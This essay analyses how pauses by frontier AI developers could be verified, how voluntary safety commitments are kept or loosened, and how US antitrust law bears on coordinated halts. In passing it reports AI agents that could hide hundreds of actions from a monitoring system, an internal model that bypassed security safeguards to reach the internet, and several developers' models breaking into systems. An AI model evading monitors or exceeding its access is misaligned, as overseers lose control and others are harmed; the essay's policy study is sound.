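Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. In the repeated game, they help mainly by reducing k, the time before others notice a breach. To confirm that a company had stopped pretraining, the evaluators would need a complete list of the computing clusters it owns or rents, records of the work running on them, and permission to question staff. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a company would find it hard to hide one from evaluators who had all of this.

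A rule about what a model may be used for is much harder to check. During the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out with new models, the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as building the next model. Tech Trenches complained that Amodei did not mention anyone checking the wait or recording which jobs use the new model. Evaluators would also need access to the most secret parts of the company, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training.

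In an early trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

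Anthropic went further on 15 October, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

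On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examines in detail:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
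- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, Altman promised evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of that promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Above all, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

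OpenAI says it must balance access against security and confidentiality, and calls the agreements a first phase. Zvi accepts that even well-meaning companies have trade secrets, which make full access expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators who work for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for this reason, and that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

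Independence is another difficulty, since the companies choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell also doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

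Checking a halt would be a narrower job than any of these. Each month, evaluators at each member could report whether the company had done any of the work it agreed to stop, without publishing test scores or designs. This would ease the worry about trade secrets and avoid revealing to rivals who was ahead. The evaluators would have to report quickly, though. METR worked on its review of Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. If exposing a breach took as long, k would be about three months.

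Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything. A warning may be enough in the repeated game, because the other developers can punish a breach by resuming their own work. It is not enough if the developer that cheated already has a decisive lead, or if resuming the race would cause the disaster the halt was meant to prevent.

### Checking across borders

According to Infobae, Amodei thinks an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement is barely achievable, and he compares it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The two governments checked those limits largely by counting missile launchers from satellites. A satellite can show a data centre and help analysts estimate how much power it uses, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers'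 questions.

Someone would therefore have to inspect the data centres or the chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Under it, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and, for thirteen years, watched the gates of one missile factory in each country. But a missile is large enough for inspectors to measure as it leaves a factory, whereas a company can copy a model to another building in minutes.

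Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check the snapshots on a sample of chips against those records. If 1% of the snapshots came from a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspectors would also have to track sales of advanced chips, because a government or company with enough uncounted chips could train a model without being detected.

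Inspectors from a rival country would probably see much less than METR does. Anthropic does not show METR its models' architecture, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine model weights that it regards as a strategic asset. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that a run broke the rules without learning much about the model. If they could, American developers would no longer have to judge Chinese progress mainly from released models, which may be months behind the ones in the laboratory. Chinese developers would also be able to check that an American halt was real.

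## Whether developers have kept promises to hold back

Evaluators with enough access could tell a coalition whether a developer had stopped work as it promised, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it stopped because of the promise. A developer complies with a norm if it does what the norm requires, but the norm has an effect only if the developer would otherwise have done something else. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, a few of which are about holding models back. Researchers have measured how well companies comply with some of these promises, but know much less about how the promises changed what companies did.

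### Compliance and effect

Suppose four developers each plan to release a new model on 1 March. If they sign a pact that forbids releases before 1 March, all four will comply and nothing will change. If the pact forbids releases before 1 June instead, two of them might wait and the other two might still release in March. Compliance falls to 50%, but the average release comes six weeks later. The first pact has the higher compliance rate even though it delays no releases, so compliance alone is a poor measure of a pact's effect.

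George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance with a treaty that has no penalties is often a sign that the treaty is shallow. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. Governments choose which treaties to write and join, so they can keep compliance high by agreeing to very little. Deeper agreements usually make cheating more tempting, so Downs and his colleagues thought they need stronger penalties. For example, a developer that breaks a promise to wait six months could gain customers and perhaps a lasting lead, while one that breaks a promise to wait a day gains almost nothing.

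They were criticising the managerial school, whose best-known members are the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes argued that governments keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time, and that failures usually result from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change. Chayes and Chayes thought penalties were expensive and seldom worked, so they preferred clearer rules, regular reporting, help for members in difficulty and pressure on members to explain themselves.

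The managerial school can reply to Downs that what a government "would have done anyway" isn't fixed. Officials who negotiate a treaty, report on it and defend their conduct to other governments may come to want what it requires. Shallow agreements can also become deeper. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in chemical production, but two years later governments built on it to agree on cuts in the Montreal Protocol.

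If the argument made by Downs and his colleagues holds for AI, developers will keep the promises that require little sacrifice and neglect or rewrite those that require a lot. Developers will instead fail mainly to keep promises that are vague or hard to carry out if Chayes and Chayes are right, and will do better once somebody clarifies those promises and asks for reports.

### From the pause letter to Seoul

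In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000 people, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

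No leading developer announced a pause, but the companies broke no promise because they had not made one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's terms for months because it had other plans. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, which released its first model in November.

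That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers made a narrower promise to let the British government test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four had not yet given it access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Companies first jointly promised to hold back dangerous models at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. They were a more international group than the signatories of any later pact among developers.

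*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In extreme cases, a signatory promises "not to develop or deploy a model" if no safeguards would bring its risks under those limits. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed this as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe, but said regulation would have to accompany it.

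The wording is as strong as any that developers have jointly signed on halting, but each company applies it to itself. The company sets the threshold, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. If a signatory never abandons a model, outsiders usually can't tell whether its safeguards always worked, its thresholds were too high, or it broke its word. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest in design of the six ways of governing AI he compared, but he included them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

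The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone can check whether they did. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve signatories had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Three of those six are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, had neither signed nor published a framework. Although the signatories came from several continents, the published frameworks came mainly from American companies.

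### Scoring the promises

The 2023 White House commitments, which preceded Seoul, included no promise to halt, but they are useful evidence because researchers have checked them company by company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They applied these to all sixteen signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

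Companies scored an average of 53% for public evidence that they had kept their commitments to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it without publishing the evidence. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had to rely on what companies published.

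The results for individual promises fit Downs's argument quite well. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues point out the market rewards. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Companies scored 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did not make models that generate either and so had nothing to label. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because the other five companies got only partial marks and could not have raised the average above 21%.

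Some of the evidence supports Chayes and Chayes. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, largely because the commitments were vague. If two researchers who have studied a promise can't agree whether a company has kept it, the company may also have honestly misunderstood it. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report on each company's progress after six months.

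Wang and colleagues' scores measure how well companies complied with the commitments, but can't show whether the commitments caused that behavior. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. The early signatories may have scored higher because they had more time to act, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that these companies' business practices already suited the commitments. To determine whether the commitments had an effect, researchers would need to know what the companies did before they signed and what similar companies did without signing.

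Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to score twelve frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that other industries took decades to develop such practices. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the third-placed framework, by G42.

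One criterion asks whether a company has a clear policy of putting development on hold until its safeguards are sufficient. No company scored more than 50%, and each of the four that reached 50% had left itself some room:

- **OpenAI** promised to halt development at its critical thresholds, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- **Anthropic** promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had already deployed.
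- **Meta** promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A rival's equally dangerous model could therefore release Meta from the promise.
- **xAI** said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

The other eight scored 25% or less. On most criteria, a company could greatly improve its score by copying the best policy among its rivals, but on halting, the best existing policy would score only 50%.

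Stelling and colleagues scored developers' framework documents rather than their behaviour, so a good score doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August 2025. A company that sets its own thresholds can thus change a promise to avoid breaking it.

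### Anthropic's change of policy

The best-known promise to halt was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The policy influenced at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause.

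In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most capable models. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry, and that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do. It still provides for delay if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

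Critics could reasonably object that the promise was meant to hold under competition. Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop is worth little if the company withdraws it when stopping becomes difficult. On the other hand, Anthropic would have misled the public by leaving a promise in its policy that it no longer meant to honour. The old promise was also less absolute than its reputation suggests. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in the 2025 version under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

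Other developers had already loosened their frameworks in 2025. In August, xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework removed a numerical benchmark for how much a model could accelerate AI research, and allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already posed. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes publicly, "including their reasons". Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had explained its changes at length, so it kept to that agreement while withdrawing its most demanding promise. They found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

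After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported. In November, Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called this and the company's other recent steps voluntary, and wrote that he hopes to formalise them over time.

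California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but may also lead them to make vaguer ones.

### OpenAI's pauses

No pact required the pauses and delays of 2026. Even the White House Accord contains no duty to halt.

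OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. At the end of that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

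Outsiders could easily confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, but not that training had stopped. The METR and Redwood researchers who worked at OpenAI that summer were there to examine its monitoring system, not to certify a pause. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's word for when the training pauses began and ended.

OpenAI lost weeks of work on its best models because of the pauses, and by shelving the release it gave up whatever a new flagship would have earned in the autumn. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that they lost ground to competitors by slowing down, but neither has said how much in total. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, less than a week after it resumed its largest run, so the August pause evidently didn't prevent a major release.

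Developers' own incidents explain these decisions better than any shared norm does. OpenAI stopped after its agents misbehaved, and it had good reason to repair a system that might attack another company. Professional expectations may also have mattered, if staff objections helped persuade it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But a shared norm should also make developers respond to one another's incidents. KTVU lists break-ins by the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and Google disclosed its own only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. If each developer reacts only to its own failures, and may keep some of them quiet, its rivals will learn of a danger late or repeat the failure.

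### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which it regarded as too dangerous for the public, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

The delay in releasing Mythos was one of the easiest to verify, because anybody could see that the public did not have it. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up. The company lost sales, but it could still use the model internally, and METR later concluded that about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress probably came from its own use of AI. A developer that withholds a model from customers but lets its researchers use it may lose revenue while keeping much of its technical lead.

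Anthropic began to withhold Mythos in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. One coincidence is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company's written commitments are a poor guide to when it will hold back. Anthropic probably delayed the release mainly because of the danger of misuse. It may also have acted out of self-interest, since a model that helped criminals would have damaged its reputation. A shared norm can't explain the delay, because no rival had agreed to wait.

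The delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model, from November until at least January, is the best example of a halt that did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur describes how Anthropic is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also improving its training data and exercises to make its models behave more reliably.

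The strongest public evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches, a hostile commentator, reports that the company told investors it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way. The prospectus doesn't establish when pretraining would otherwise have started, or whether it has started since. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably check whether it has started.

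Six weeks is a substantial delay if rivals are only a few months behind, as Amodei argues. Moving senior staff may set Anthropic back more than the dates suggest, because many of the first employees to move came from the teams that make its models more capable. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that the morning's rise in Anthropic's shares had grown to 15.9% by the close.

Self-interest explains part of this delay too. Anthropic would lose its most valuable property if someone stole its next model, so it might well have spent several weeks on security even if it had no concern for the public. By Downs's test, only the time beyond that counts as restraint, and nobody outside the company knows how much there was. Reputation probably explains some of the rest. Amodei had been asking the whole industry to slow down since September, and a critic had dared Anthropic to go first. He presents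 the delay and the company's other steps as evidence that it believes in the principles it wants legislators to adopt. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, he is a norm entrepreneur accepting part of the burden of his own norm. The norm would be affecting others if a rival also postponed a training run it could safely have started, but no shared halt had followed by early December.

Anthropic announced two less prominent steps at the same time. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued. The limit on internal use may matter more, because such use seems to drive much of Anthropic's progress. Outsiders would also find that limit much harder to verify than a postponed release.

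Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one also restricts internal use, but it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He concedes in the essay announcing the wait that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". How much the rule slows Anthropic depends on how soon its researchers used to start relying on new models. If they normally spent two weeks testing a model first, the rule changes nothing, and perfect compliance would be an example of a shallow commitment. If they normally put it to work the same day, they now have to wait two weeks to use each new model for research. Anthropic could show which is true by publishing how soon its researchers began using earlier models.

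Zuckerberg argues that companies can hold back without a common rule, citing Meta's own delayed model. The delays of 2026 show that they sometimes will. But OpenAI acted after its own agents misbehaved, and Anthropic delayed pretraining when it had valuable secrets to protect. We can't tell from either case what a company would do if it had a finished model, saw no danger in it and expected a rival to release first.

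### Responsible Care

Chemical companies faced a similar problem after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, so each company's reputation depended partly on how its competitors behaved. At the end of the 1980s the main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but at first the association did not send outside auditors or impose explicit penalties.

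Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year, whether or not their owners belong to any programme. King and Lenox used these reports for roughly 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. They then examined which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

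Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions fell across the industry during those years, so a study of members alone could easily have attributed their improvement to the programme. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit sanctions, some companies had joined for the reputation and then done little. Their comparison was not an experiment, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. But it directly tests whether the programme had an effect, which the AI studies can't do because they score only companies that made promises.

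In the mid-2000s the association began to require independent certification. Outside auditors now visit members' headquarters and plants, and members must renew their certificates every three years. But the auditors mainly check whether a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution, so a certified company can still pollute more than an uncertified competitor. Lower emissions after certification would not prove that the audits worked, since emissions had been falling before the audits began. The auditors under the White House Accord could likewise approve a developer's controls without learning whether it has ever held anything back.

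King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because every factory had to publish comparable figures. Frontier developers publish release dates but rarely say when they begin pretraining or start using a model internally. If the law required every developer to record those dates, researchers could compare companies that promised to slow down with those that didn't, and each company's delays before and after its promise.

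## Competition law and agreements among rival developers

Each developer that held back in 2026 decided to do so on its own. Developers could bind one another most directly with a contract that set a date for everyone to stop and made anyone who carried on pay damages. That contract might be illegal in the United States. If it were, a court would probably refuse to enforce it, customers could sue the companies that signed it, and in a serious case the Justice Department could prosecute the executives who negotiated it.

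### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade. For example, a baker who promises all of Friday's bread to one café can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without asking what effect they had. Felstead explains that this per se rule usually covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. If the only two bakeries in a town agree that each will bake no more than 100 loaves a day, they break the law even if the price of bread never rises and they only wanted to waste less.

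Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits on the facts of each case. If the two bakeries paid for a shared laboratory to check flour for mould, they would stop competing on testing, but their customers might get safer bread at a lower price.

The ancillary-restraints doctrine covers restrictive promises that are part of a legitimate deal. Suppose one baker buys another's shop, and the seller promises not to open a new one on the same street for two years. Nobody would pay much for the shop without that promise, so a court would apply the rule of reason. If one baker paid the other to stay off the street without buying the shop, the per se rule would apply.

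If two AI developers agreed to test each other's unreleased models for three weeks and to release neither until the tests ended, they could argue that the delay was ancillary to the testing. A six-month halt during which they also shared a few test results would be much harder to defend, because the halt would be the main purpose of the deal. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that promise to slow down together from companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

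A good motive gives an agreement among competitors only limited protection. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among members before the US Supreme Court, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that the rule of reason does not allow a defense based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement to slow AI development once a court classes it as a bare limit on output.

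Developers could still argue that safety makes their product better, since customers don't want a model that breaks into other companies' systems. That is a reasonable defence of a common safety test, but a weaker defence of a halt, because the main beneficiaries of a halt may be people who never bought the model. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't attacked as anyone's customer. American courts usually give little weight to benefits outside the market where competition is harmed.

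### The four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing differ in who decides that developers must stop, and Felstead analysed the legality of each.

In the version that relies on public pressure, developers make no promises to one another. Each stops because the public would criticise it for continuing. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. For example, two petrol stations on the same corner can legally watch each other's prices and charge the same, as long as each decides for itself.

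A pausing agreement is far riskier. The developers would sign a contract to stop certain work whenever one member's model failed a test. As rivals, they would be agreeing to curtail research, development and supply, which courts ordinarily condemn under the per se rule.

With Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor, each developer would sign a contract with the auditor rather than with its rivals. But each would still promise to stop when another developer's model failed, and Felstead thinks these promises may work like a joint limit on output. American courts have found conspiracies among companies that dealt only with a common middleman, where each knew that its rivals were making the same promise. Felstead thinks developers would have a better case for being judged under the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests were objective and left little room for discretion.

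If a law or regulation requires the pause, developers that obey it don't violate competition law at all.

Until the government steps in, a stronger commitment carries more legal risk, because the features that would make a halt work also make it look more like a cartel. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that companies can keep up a price-fixing agreement only if they can detect secret price cuts. Members of a shared halt would similarly need to detect secret training. A monthly report to rivals on whether each had stopped would help, but it would also give a prosecutor evidence of an agreement. Embedded evaluators carry no such risk when a company invites them in on its own, as Anthropic did. Holland & Knight note that this step requires no coordination among competitors.

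Even a conditional offer to halt can draw scrutiny from competition authorities. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, an American publisher of advertising inserts, told investors how his company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. Valassis settled in 2006. An AI developer that publicly offers to stop if others stop is making the same kind of conditional offer, though for a far better reason.

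### What the research law protects

Congress has already relaxed antitrust rules for rivals that do research together, through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which it first passed in 1984 and widened in 1993. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, testing or production, and to the work of bodies that set technical standards, but it gives no immunity. Joint venture members that notify the Justice Department and the FTC also limit what they would have to pay if they lost an antitrust suit.

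A customer who wins an ordinary case under the Sherman Act collects three times the loss, but a proper notification limits damages to the loss itself. If ten million subscribers had each lost $10, the companies would owe $100 million after a proper notification instead of $300 million.

Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that jointly design tests in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, or that exchange technical benchmarks. It does not cover agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide a product, or that divide a market. It also excludes exchanges of information about matters such as prices and sales unless the joint project reasonably requires them. The Act protects only people who make or carry out a contract, so it would not protect two chief executives who had only an informal understanding.

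A joint delay of a release is thus very likely outside the Act. A joint halt in training is harder to classify. A model in training isn't yet a product on sale, but the members would be agreeing not to do research, so their agreement may not qualify as a research venture. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to cover pauses that respond to a narrowly defined safety trigger, last for a limited time, and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

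### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem himself in his September essay. He wanted the government to mediate discussions among developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

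The request may have grown since then, or different companies may have asked for different things. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let rivals discuss what they had found in their models, but it might not let them agree on when to train the next ones.

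FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, using the business term for an advantage that keeps competitors out (Mondaq). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, also said that an antitrust waiver would entrench the incumbents. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

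Whether an agreement would entrench the leading companies depends on its terms. If the leaders wrote safety requirements that only a rich company could meet, and Congress then made them law, newcomers would suffer. But if the leaders stopped training for six months, smaller developers would be free to catch up. An exemption that covered both kinds of agreement would deserve Ferguson's suspicion more than one that covered only a halt by the leaders.

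The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, said anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's analysis, the statement is a good template for sharing an AI model's vulnerabilities or reports of misuse, but does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

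Former officials saw no need for an exemption either. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous and defective products. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

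These critics are probably right about tests, incident reports and technical warnings. Kanter's second point is harder to accept for a halt, because it assumes that a company can be safe alone, and several developers say that they can't wait unless their rivals do too. Khan would reply that the government should then set the requirement, but under either her answer or Kanter's, rivals still couldn't agree on timing.

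### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. Their central allegation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), is that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs say this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

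The plaintiffs object to rivals that "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", much as the Supreme Court objected to the engineers' society. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs call the plan a shortcut that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

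Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Such an objection would be very unlikely to succeed, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors that jointly petition the government, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Developers can therefore lobby together for a compulsory halt that they may not be able to arrange themselves.

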